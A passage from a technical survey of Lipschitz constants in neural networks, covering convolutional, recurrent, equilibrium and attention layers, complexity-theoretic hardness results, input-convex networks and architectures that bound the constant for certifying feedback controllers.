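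However, neighbouring patches overlap, and the proof counts a shared pixel as several separate inputs, so the formula can give a number below the true constant. For example, with a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 filter of ones, each of the four outputs is a sum of four pixels and has constant 2. The formula gives $64^{1/4}$, about 2.83, but the constant of the whole layer is 3. Multiplying the result by the square root of the largest number of patches that share a pixel gives a valid bound. If four patches share a pixel, this factor is 2, which would raise the digit classifier's figure above its product bound. The second network's 250-fold improvement is large enough that some of it would remain after several such corrections, but 1.48 million isn't a proven bound without them.

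### Recurrent and equilibrium networks

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state h, which serves as its memory, and updates it with each new input:

$$h_{t+1} = \varphi(W h_t + U x_t + b).$$

For a fixed number of steps, we can write a recurrent network as a feedforward network with the same weights in every layer, so the earlier methods apply. But a controller may run for millions of steps, and a bound that grows with every step eventually becomes useless.

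If the activation function φ has constant 1, two runs with different inputs satisfy

$$\|\Delta h_{t+1}\| \le \|W\|\,\|\Delta h_t\| + \|U\|\,\|\Delta x_t\|.$$

Each step multiplies the old difference by at most ‖W‖ and adds a new one. With ‖W‖ = 1.1, the bound on the effect of a single input grows by a factor of about 12,500 over 99 further steps. With ‖W‖ below 1, old differences fade, and adding up all their effects gives a bound that holds for any number of steps:

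$$\frac{\|U\|}{1-\|W\|}.$$

This bound is very sensitive to the estimate of ‖W‖ when ‖W‖ is close to 1. With ‖U‖ = 1, raising the estimate from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the bound from 50 to 100.

The condition ‖W‖ < 1 is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the second neuron feeds the first with weight 10 and there are no other recurrent connections. Then ‖W‖ = 10, but the effect of any change to the state disappears after two steps. Measuring the second neuron in units 100 times smaller reduces the weight to 0.1 without changing what the network computes. A semidefinite program can search for such a change of units, much as it searches for a Lyapunov function.

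State-space layers, which replace recurrent layers in some sequence models, update their memory linearly, with no activation function. For example, if the memory follows $h_{t+1} = 0.9h_t + x_t$ and the output is $h_t$, a constant input of 1 eventually produces an output of 10. This is also the layer's exact Lipschitz constant when whole sequences are measured in the Euclidean norm. A state-space layer has a finite constant that holds for sequences of any length if every eigenvalue of its memory matrix is smaller than 1 in magnitude. The inequality that Pauli and colleagues use for convolutions also covers these layers, and it gives the exact constant for a single layer. It doesn't cover selective state-space layers, whose matrices depend on the current input. These layers may have no global constant, because multiplying an input by a factor that grows with the input behaves like x².

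An equilibrium network has no fixed number of layers. Its output is a vector z that solves

$$z = \varphi(Wz + Ux + b).$$

If ‖W‖ < 1, there is exactly one solution, and its Lipschitz constant is again at most ‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖). For a single ReLU neuron with U = 1, no bias and W = 0.5, the output is 2x for positive x, so the bound of 2 is exact. With W = −0.5, the output for positive x is x/1.5, and the bound is three times too high because the norm ignores the sign of W. With W = −3, the norm condition fails, but the network still has one solution for every input, and its Lipschitz constant is only 1/4. With W = 2, the equation has two solutions at x = −1, 0 and 1, so it doesn't define a function and has no Lipschitz constant.

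### Why standard attention has no global constant

An attention layer receives a sequence of n vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. In a language model a token represents a word or part of a word. The weights depend on how well the tokens match:

$$y_i = V\sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_k)}.$$

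V and A contain trained weights, and the formula for P is called softmax. Softmax has a finite Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues correct its commonly reported value from 1 to 1/2. But attention applies softmax to products of the inputs and then multiplies the result by the inputs again, and products can be arbitrarily steep.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the whole layer has no finite constant in any of the usual norms. The argument is easiest to follow when tokens are single numbers and A = V = 1. If $x_1 = 0$, every product $x_1x_j$ is zero, so token 1 gives equal weight to all tokens. The slope of its output with respect to $x_1$ is then

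$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac1n + \text{variance of } x_1,\dots,x_n.$$

With the tokens 0, r and −r, the slope is 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100. At r = 100, raising token 1 from 0 to 0.1 shifts almost all its attention to the token at 100, and its output rises from 0 to nearly 100. The slope grows without limit as r increases, so no finite L works for all inputs. Kim and colleagues show that this is still true when the layer has biases.

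### Bounds when the tokens are limited in size

If no token is longer than R, attention does have a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved the Euclidean bound

$$L \le \sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

which grows like √n with the length of the sequence. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = R = 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. For the masked attention that text generators use, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, 4n + 1 becomes n + 1.

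Growth like √n is unavoidable in the worst case. If every token attends to the same one, moving that token by 1 moves all n outputs by 1, so the combined Euclidean change is √n. Castin and colleagues prove a lower bound of nearly √n when V is the identity matrix and n is far below $e^{2\gamma R^2}$, where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In the trained language models BERT and GPT-2, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000, so real sequences are always short enough to meet this condition.

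The bounds are tight only in how they depend on n. Since ‖A‖ is at least γ, the upper bound is at least about 350√n when γR² is 100, so it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 350 or more. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on n,

$$\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With ‖V‖ = 1, this is about 30 when ‖A‖R² is 1 and about 10⁸⁹ when it is 100.

On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the slope of attention layers in BERT and an untrained GPT-2 grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, more slowly than the worst-case √n. At that rate, going from 2 to 100 tokens would make a layer about 2.7 times steeper, compared with seven times for √n. Inputs designed to be difficult, with one token in one place and all the others together in another, produced growth like √n. In the trained GPT-2, the slope could grow even faster than √n on real text. This doesn't contradict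 the theorem, because R was not fixed there, and longer passages appear to have had tokens of a different size.

These bounds suit a controller that attends to a fixed number of past sensor readings, because its sequence length never changes and the sensors' range limits the first layer's inputs. An engineer still has to derive the input limits for each later layer from the layers before it.

Transformers, the networks built from attention layers, usually limit the size of tokens with normalisation layers. RMSNorm, for example, divides each token by the root mean square of its entries, so the attention layer always receives tokens of bounded length. But normalisation can also magnify small differences between inputs. Dividing a vector by its length turns (0.001, 0) into (1, 0) and (−0.001, 0) into (−1, 0), which magnifies the difference a thousandfold, and the factor grows without limit as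 the vectors get shorter. Software normally adds a small number ε to the mean square before taking the root, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but with ε = 0.00001 it is still about 316. Twelve such layers would contribute a factor of 10³⁰ to a product bound.

### Attention layers with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that has a finite global constant. It compares tokens by distance instead of by product:

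$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_Q^\top x_i - W_K^\top x_j\|^2}{\sqrt{D/H}}\right).$$

Here D is the length of a token, H is the number of parallel attention heads, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices that must be equal. This puts each token at distance zero from itself, so it always gets the largest weight in its own average, and distant tokens get almost none. In one dimension with unit weights, the weighted variance of the tokens 0, r and −r is now at most 0.47 for any r.

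For sequences of N tokens, the bound grows like log N in the largest-entry norm and like √N log N in the Euclidean norm. With D = H and weight norms of 1, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the first bound from about 11.5 to 18.7. Kim and colleagues compared this bound with lower bounds from gradient ascent for one-dimensional tokens. The two grew at similar rates, but Kim and colleagues leave open how much of the gap between them is due to looseness in the upper bound. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) instead derives bounds by measuring distances between distributions of tokens, which also allows comparisons between sequences of different lengths.

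Kim and colleagues tested the layer in small models that predict text one character at a time. In the last column of this table, they also divided each attention layer by its bound so that it couldn't magnify a change in its input. Lower losses are better:

| Layers | Standard attention | Distance attention | Distance attention ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
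| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

All of these runs used a fixed learning rate, with which standard attention failed to train beyond ten layers. It can train at greater depth with a carefully tuned schedule. The guarantee reduced accuracy in shallow models, but adding layers recovered most of it.

The transformer LipsFormer introduced another design, scaled cosine similarity attention, which rescales the vectors to a standard length before comparing them. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) lists an upper bound on this attention's Lipschitz constant. The rescaling needs a positive ε, for the same reason as RMSNorm. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues warn in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that LipsFormer's official code may make a bound impossible by setting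 ε to zero.

Castin and colleagues point out that when sequences vary in length, dividing attention by a bound large enough for every length would greatly weaken the layer on short sequences. This problem doesn't arise when the length is fixed, as in many image models.

### Transformers trained to meet a bound

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a Lipschitz bound on a whole transformer throughout training. To do this, they removed the normalisation layers, changed the attention and residual connections, and limited the norm of every weight matrix. A standard residual connection, x + f(x), can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if f has a constant of 1, so 24 such layers could have a constant of 2²⁴, about 17 million. Averaging x and f(x) would keep the constant at or below 1.

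A new method for limiting the weights reduces only the singular values that are too large, whereas ordinary spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix. It works with Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum norm, so the correction after each update can be just strong enough to keep the matrix within its limit.

A model with 2 million weights, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a bound below 2. The results for models with 145 million weights, trained on internet text, show a much steeper trade-off:

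| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly constrained | below 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Standard | none | 39.4% |

These bounds measure vectors by the root mean square of their entries, so we can't compare them directly with Euclidean ones.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an accurate transformer has to be that steep. Newhouse and colleagues computed it by multiplying and adding the constants of the components, the approach that was already off by about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet-50. They also measured the largest value inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which was 160 in the loosely constrained model and 148,480 in the standard one. Small values on one batch suggest that the network is far from the worst case the bound allows, but they don't limit its slope, because a function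 can stay between −1 and 1 and still change arbitrarily fast.

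## What does complexity theory rule out?

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network, and none can approximate it within a fixed factor for every network with two hidden layers. P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

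### One hidden layer

Scaman and Virmaux proved the first result of this kind: it is NP-hard to decide whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most a given number, even with one hidden layer and no biases. Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Max-Cut, a special case of that problem, shows how a network can encode it.

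Max-Cut asks for a way to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To turn a graph into a network, give each edge an arrow, and create one input per edge and one hidden neuron per node. Each neuron adds the inputs of the edges that leave its node and subtracts those of the edges that arrive. The output is the sum of the neurons. For a triangle with edge inputs a, b and c, the network is

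$$f(a,b,c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c-b).$$

Each activation pattern splits the nodes into two groups, the neurons that are on and the neurons that are off. If both ends of an edge are on, its input appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If only one end is on, the slope with respect to that input is 1 or −1. The gradient's Euclidean length is therefore the square root of the number of edges between the groups. In a connected graph, every activation pattern occurs except all-on and all-off, which cut no edges. So the Lipschitz constant is exactly the square root of the number of edges in the largest cut. For the triangle, the largest cut has two edges and the constant is √2. A fast algorithm for the constant would also solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

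Stability proofs need upper bounds, which are harder to prove than lower bounds. One linear region with slope 5 is enough to prove that the constant is at least 5. If every correct upper bound also had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, the class whose "no" answers have short evidence, and most researchers doubt that too. If the two classes do differ, some networks have correct upper bounds with no short proof, and on those networks branch and bound needs an enormous number of regions no matter how it chooses its cuts.

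### Few inputs

The Max-Cut network has an input for every edge, but many controllers have only a few inputs. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most about $n^d$ linear regions, so for any fixed d an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time. However, $n^d$ grows exponentially with d. For 100 neurons, it is 100 million with four inputs and 10²⁴ with twelve.

A running time like $2^d n^2$ would be far better, since 100 neurons and twelve inputs would take only 41 million steps. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time $g(d)$ times a polynomial in the input's size, where g can be any function and the polynomial's exponent doesn't depend on d. Froese and colleagues proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would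 give one for every problem in a class called W[1]. Researchers believe this is impossible.

Their proof encodes the search for a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. The nodes of the graph come in k colours, and the question is whether there is a clique with exactly one node of each colour. The network has one input $x_c$ for each colour c, whose value selects a node of that colour:

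- Each node gets a whole number. The numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum.
- For each colour, a node gadget outputs a spike of height 1 whenever $x_c$ is within 1/8 of the number of a node with that colour, and 0 otherwise. Its sides have slope 8.
- For each pair of colours, an edge gadget does the same for the sum of the two inputs. It has a spike around each sum that belongs to an edge, with sides of slope 4. Since all sums differ, the sum identifies the edge.

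Each spike takes three ReLUs, and the output is the sum of all $T = k + k(k-1)/2$ gadgets (6 for k = 3). If the graph has a coloured clique, the input that selects it puts every gadget at its peak, and the output is T. If there is no such clique, then at every input at least one gadget outputs zero, so the output never exceeds T − 1.

To turn this difference in height into a difference in slope, Froese and colleagues add one more input y and replace every $x_c$ with $x_c + Ty$. Raising y now moves all the gadgets at once. A node gadget on the rising side of a spike contributes 8T to the slope in the y direction. An edge gadget also contributes 8T, because its sides are half as steep but its sum moves twice as fast. With a clique, all T gadgets can rise together, so the constant is at least 8T². Without one, at most T − 1 gadgets are active at once, and each contributes a gradient of length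 at most 8(T + 1), so the constant is at most

$$8(T+1)(T-1) = 8T^2 - 8.$$

For k = 3, the constant is at least 288 if there is a clique and at most 280 if there isn't. Computing the exact constant of a network with only k + 1 inputs is therefore enough to determine whether the clique exists. The argument works for all norms of the form $(\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$, including the sum of absolute entries (p = 1), the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and, as a limit, the largest absolute entry (p = ∞).

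The two cases differ by less than 3% for k = 3, and the gap shrinks as the cliques get larger. For k = 10 the values are 24,200 and 24,192. This reduction therefore rules out fast exact computation but not a fast bound that is 10% too high, which would be accurate enough for most stability proofs.

Each additional hidden layer moves the problem up one level of the W-hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, that researchers believe get strictly harder. Froese and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard for a fixed number of inputs if the number of layers is unlimited. The chain of tent functions in the first section suggests why, since its number of pieces doubles with every layer even with a single input.

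### Two hidden layers rule out every factor

One more ReLU removes the comfort of a small gap. Take the clique network without the extra input y, subtract T − ½ from its output and apply a ReLU:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(x) - T + \tfrac12\big).$$

If there is no clique, f never exceeds T − 1, so F is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If there is a clique, F rises to ½ at the input that selects it. For k = 3, the slope of F just below that peak is 16 with respect to each input, with 8 coming from a node gadget and 4 from each of two edge gadgets.

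An algorithm guaranteed to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor, whether 10 or a billion, must return 0 when the constant is 0 and a positive number otherwise, so it could detect the clique. Froese and colleagues credit the NP-hardness of approximation within any factor to an earlier paper led by Froese. They also show that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

The result also holds for networks whose Lipschitz constant is never zero. The network $x_1 + 10^6 F(x)$ has a constant of 1 if there is no clique and of at least 16 million if there is one. Larger weights make the ratio arbitrarily large.

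The local constant is just as hard to approximate on a box whose size is known in advance, because such a box contains all the spikes. Unlike for network B, the difficulty doesn't come from a coincidence in the weights. The output of f − T + ½ is either at least ½ somewhere or at most −½ everywhere, so sufficiently small changes to the weights don't change the answer on the box.

Unless P equals NP, every fast method, including those in the earlier sections and any not yet invented, is therefore arbitrarily loose on some network with two hidden layers. The example of chained copies of network B already proved this for methods that use only the weights, without assuming that P differs from NP, but the new result also covers methods that use the biases and the input region.

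The trick fails with one hidden layer because each neuron's kink lies along a hyperplane that runs across the whole input space, so the network can't be zero everywhere except for a bump in one place. An algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether such a network is constant by grouping neurons whose kinks coincide and checking whether the kinks in each group cancel.

### Which assumption does the older theorem need?

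In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within a factor of about $d^{1-c}$, for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. This holds when the input norm is the largest absolute entry or the sum of absolute entries. For a description of size one million and c = 0.1, the factor is about 250,000, ignoring a constant multiplier.

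Later papers describe the theorem differently. Froese and colleagues call it an NP-hardness result for that same factor, and Wang and colleagues call it NP-hardness within a constant factor. Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. ETH is the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. It turned out to be false in October 2026, so the theorem as stated no longer rules anything out.

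The conclusion still holds. Jordan and Dimakis relate the Lipschitz constant to the largest independent set of a graph, a set of nodes of which no two are joined. They cite the difficulty of approximating such sets as a consequence of ETH, but complexity theorists have known since 2006 that it is NP-hard. If the reduction from graphs to networks takes only polynomial time, as such reductions normally do, P ≠ NP is enough. Either way, the zero-or-positive argument above proves the conclusion for both of their norms, bounded regions and every approximation factor, assuming only P ≠ NP.

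### What can be approximated

For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues proved that a semidefinite program approximates the formal constant, the largest slope over all on/off patterns, within a fixed factor. In the Euclidean norm the factor is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25. If changes in the input are measured by their largest entry, the factor is Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783 but not known exactly.

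The method replaces a choice of signs with a choice of directions. Take the function $|d_1\cdot x| + |d_2\cdot x| + |d_3\cdot x|$ from the section on semidefinite programming, in which the directions are 60° apart. Its slope is $t_1d_1 + t_2d_2 + t_3d_3$, where each $t_i$ is 1 or −1, and the squared length of the slope is

$$3 + t_1t_2 + t_2t_3 - t_1t_3.$$

To make this large, the first two signs should agree, the last two should agree, and the first and third should differ. These conditions can't all hold, so the maximum is 4. The program replaces each sign with a vector of length 1, and each product of signs with the inner product of the vectors. If the first and third vectors each point 60° away from the second, on opposite sides of it, the three terms contribute ½ each and the total is 4.5. The resulting bound is √4.5, or about 2.12, compared with a formal constant of 2.

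LipSDP gives the same bound for this function. Wang and colleagues show that, for networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of their Euclidean program and has the same optimal value. LipSDP's bound is therefore at most about 25% above the formal constant of such a network.

No polynomial-time method can improve on this factor for all networks in the Euclidean case unless P equals NP. For the largest-entry norm, the corresponding result also assumes the unique games conjecture, an unproven statement about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate. For values of p strictly between 1 and 2, even the formal constant is hard to approximate within factors that grow almost like a power of the network's size. At p = 1, the formal constant is easy to compute because it is the largest possible entry of the gradient. For each input, one can switch on only the neurons that increase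 the slope, then only those that decrease it, and compare the totals.

A bound within 25% of the formal constant can still be far from the true one. Consider the staircase

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + \cdots$$

with 100 neurons. Its slope alternates between 1 and 0, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant is 50, because it allows all the neurons with a plus sign to be on while all those with a minus sign are off.

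### Input-convex networks

The formal and true constants coincide for one-hidden-layer networks whose output weights are never negative. These networks are input-convex, meaning that every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Engineers have used input-convex networks in optimal control and other areas. A Lyapunov function, whose Lipschitz constant matters for the grid method, can be convex, but a controller often isn't, for example if its command levels off at both ends of its range.

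Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, relate the Lipschitz constant of such a network to a geometric shape called a zonotope. Once the output weights are scaled to 1, the network's gradient is the sum of the weight vectors $w_i$ of the neurons that are on. The zonotope contains every sum $\lambda_1w_1 + \dots + \lambda_nw_n$ with each $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. Its corners are exactly the gradients of the linear regions, and the longest vector in a zonotope ends at a corner. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector in the zonotope, measured in the dual norm.

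The biases don't matter, because deleting them leaves the constant of an input-convex network unchanged. Call the network without biases $f_0$. It equals the largest of the products $a\cdot x$ over all the gradients a, so

$$L(f) = \max_{\|x\|\le 1} f_0(x).$$

A convex function on a flat-sided region reaches its maximum at a corner, so the difficulty of finding the maximum depends on the number of corners, which the norm determines. If the norm is the sum of absolute entries, the region has 2d corners, each with one input set to 1 or −1 and the rest set to 0. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, the region is a cube with $2^d$ corners. This explains two positive results by Froese and colleagues for input-convex networks of any depth. The Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time under the sum norm, and computing it is fixed-parameter tractable under the largest-entry norm.

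The triangle network from the Max-Cut example is input-convex and has no biases. Its output is 1 at (1, 0, 0) and at the other five points where one input is ±1 and the rest are 0, so its Lipschitz constant for the sum norm is 1. At the cube corner (1, 1, −1) its output is 2, which is its constant for the largest-entry norm.

The Euclidean ball has no corners, so there is no finite list of points to check. One can still approximate the constant by evaluating $f_0$ in many directions. If the best direction is at most an angle θ away from one of those tried, the largest value found is at least cos θ times the true constant. Dividing by cos θ then gives a guaranteed upper bound. For an accuracy of 1%, the angle can be 8.1°. The number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of inputs:

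| Norm of the input change | 4 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute entries, exact | 8 | 24 |
| Largest entry, exact | 16 | 4,096 |
| Euclidean, within 1% | over 1,600 | over 18 billion |

The time per evaluation depends only on the size of the network, so this is a fixed-parameter approximation. The number of directions grows like $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ for a relative error ε. According to Das and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues handles networks with one hidden layer, for every p strictly between 1 and infinity, with a deterministic algorithm whose running time depends on ε in the same way.

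Whether the exact constant is also fixed-parameter tractable for those norms was an open problem at COLT in 2025. Das and colleagues proved that computing it is W[1]-hard for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, even with one hidden layer. The clique network of Froese and colleagues doesn't prove this, because its spikes need negative output weights. The new proof reduces the problem of finding a k-node clique to a network with 2k inputs.

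At least three other proofs appeared independently at about the same time. An AI pipeline produced one for the Euclidean norm, with 2k + 1 inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved the Euclidean case with 11k + 1 inputs, and Cao and colleagues proved it for all rational p with 2k + 1. All four proofs build a zonotope from points on or near a circle (or its equivalent in another norm), and the position on the circle encodes the choice of a node. All points on the circle are equally far from the centre, so the encoding itself doesn't favour one node over another.

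### What the refutation of ETH changes

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false, with a version that a computer had checked. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm behind it. It solves 3-SAT with n variables in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

multiplied by a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which ETH said was impossible. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input.

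NP-hardness doesn't depend on ETH, so the results on exact computation and on approximation within any factor still hold. Whether P equals NP is still open.

The claims about running time, by contrast, are no longer supported. Froese and colleagues, in a version dated September 2026, argued in two steps that checking all $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions of a network with ℓ layers is essentially optimal. First, ETH implies that no algorithm finds cliques of size k among n nodes in time $g(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, where o(k) grows more slowly than k. Second, since the clique network has only k + 1 inputs, an algorithm that found Lipschitz constants in time $g(d)\,N^{o(d)}$, where N is the size of the network's description, would find cliques too quickly. The second step is still correct, but the first has lost its support. The same is true of the optimality claims by Das and colleagues, and of Cao and colleagues'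 argument that the approximation needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

The Computational Complexity post points out that the consequences of ETH, including the one about cliques, could still be true if ETH were false. Nobody has yet found a way to compute Lipschitz constants with a much smaller exponent than enumeration needs. Even a faster clique algorithm wouldn't provide one, because the reduction turns cliques into networks and not the other way round.

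W[1]-hardness is between these two cases. The theorems hold without any assumption, since they only compare the Lipschitz problem with others. But concluding that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists requires assuming that W[1] contains problems that aren't fixed-parameter tractable. This could be derived from ETH before ETH was refuted, and now it has to be assumed separately. The refutation removes one reason to believe it but doesn't disprove it.

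OpenAI's new algorithm also doesn't help compute Lipschitz constants in practice. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Translating the problem into 3-SAT would be another obstacle. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT takes too many variables. The same is probably true of computing Lipschitz constants. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, only 200 neurons switch on or off, but there are more than 10,000 weights, and a 3-SAT version would have to encode the arithmetic for all of them.

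### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness theorem rules out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every network. It doesn't identify the networks on which a given method fails or show that training produces any of them. The clique networks have narrow spikes at positions that encode a graph, spread over a range that can grow as the cube of the number of nodes. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent on sensor data would produce anything similar.

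The theorems also describe how computation grows with network size, so we can't use them to predict how long one particular controller with 64 neurons will take. Jordan and Dimakis note that their LipMIP method takes exponential time in the worst case, but that the solvers it relies on usually finish far sooner. Even so, exact methods failed to finish on some small trained networks.

The Lipschitz constant can be easier to estimate for a typical network than in the worst case. For very wide random networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues' formula gives the Euclidean constant up to a fixed factor with high probability, without any search. We have no such formula for trained networks, but the hardness theorems don't rule one out.

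For the same reason, complexity theory doesn't explain most of the looseness in today's bounds. The product bound is loose on deep networks such as ResNet-50 mainly because of how it is computed. Other polynomial-time methods avoid part of that error on many smaller networks.

The worst case matters more when the network comes from someone with a reason to hide a steep spot. A supplier could choose a clique first, build the graph around it and add the corresponding spike to a controller that otherwise behaves well. Sampling would almost certainly miss the spike. NP-hardness alone doesn't prove that a better search would also miss it, because finding a planted clique can be easier than finding a clique in the hardest graphs.

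## Can controllers be certified without estimating the constant of a trained network?

Yes, there are two ways to do this. An engineer can build the network so that its Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen limit, whatever weights training produces. This restricts which controllers the network can learn. Alternatively, a computer can check the whole feedback loop for stability without first computing the network's Lipschitz constant, but the resulting proof holds only for that network and one model of the physics.

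### Layers that cannot exceed a limit

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying its output by γ gives a network with a constant of at most γ. In the loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.4\,\pi(x_k)$, the small-gain argument works for any controller with π(0) = 0 and a constant below 1.25. A network built with γ = 1.2 therefore keeps this loop stable at every stage of training. To ensure π(0) = 0, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* subtracts the network's output at zero, which doesn't change its slopes.

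ReLUs have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the task is to keep the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below 1. In spectral normalisation, the method used for the Neural Lander drone, training adjusts a matrix V freely and the network uses $W = V/\|V\|$. Estimating ‖V‖ by power iteration can give too small a value and leave W with a norm slightly above 1, so a proof needs a final check with a guaranteed upper bound on each norm.

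Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value of each weight matrix, and the others can be much smaller. Suppose each of ten layers preserves one direction and halves all the others. An input change that has no component along the preserved direction at any layer shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, so the network's Lipschitz constant may be far below the limit set by normalisation.

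Orthogonal layers avoid this by setting every singular value to 1. One way to build them is the Cayley transform, which takes any square matrix P and computes

$$A = P - P^\top, \qquad W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

Since $A^\top = -A$, $W^\top W$ is the identity, so W preserves the length of every vector. For example, if P is a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, W is a rotation by 90 degrees. W stays orthogonal however training changes P.

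### What ReLU networks lose

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that limiting each layer separately rules out some simple functions. Their theorem covers networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation functions act on one neuron at a time, never decrease and have slope at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but isn't linear, so no such network can compute it, however deep.

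The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output to the input. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so it can have length 1 at the input only if no layer shortens it. A ReLU that is off sets its component of the gradient to zero, so every ReLU that affects the output has to be on, and then the network is linear.

Network A has one hidden layer and computes |x|, but its product bound is 2. Shrinking its weights to meet a limit of 1 halves the slope, giving |x|/2, and no other choice of weights within that limit gives a steeper symmetrical V.

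The layer-by-layer limit causes the problem, not ReLU networks themselves. Splittgerber trained ReLU networks without any limit to approximate |x|. In most of the 20 runs, the true constant was very close to 1, but the product bound averaged almost three times the true value. A limit of 1 on the product would have excluded these networks.

Anil and colleagues replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of neuron outputs. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it never shortens the gradient. To compute |x|, the hidden layer produces $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, sorting puts the larger number first, and the output layer has weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The result is

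$$\tfrac12|x| + \tfrac12|x| = |x|,$$

and both weight matrices have norm 1.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. Their proof limits the largest row sum of each matrix after the first. They left open whether the result holds when the spectral norm is limited instead, although they had found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

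In one experiment, the networks had to reproduce cone-shaped functions of 128 inputs, where the best possible function would score 1. At a depth of seven, ReLU networks scored 0.60, networks that sort pairs scored 0.95, and networks that sort a whole layer scored 1.00. The effect was weaker on a practical task. A ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with orthogonal layers and a slope limit of 10 reached slopes of about 8 on its training data, while the sorting version came much closer to 10.

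*Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses networks with a preset Lipschitz constant in a controller that makes a robot follow a reference model. Orthogonal layers and sorting guarantee only an upper bound on the constant, although the paper describes it as exact. For example, if the first layer maps x to $(x, x)/\sqrt2$ and the output weights are $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, both matrices have norm 1 but the output is always zero. An upper bound is enough for a stability proof.

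### Layers built from the semidefinite condition

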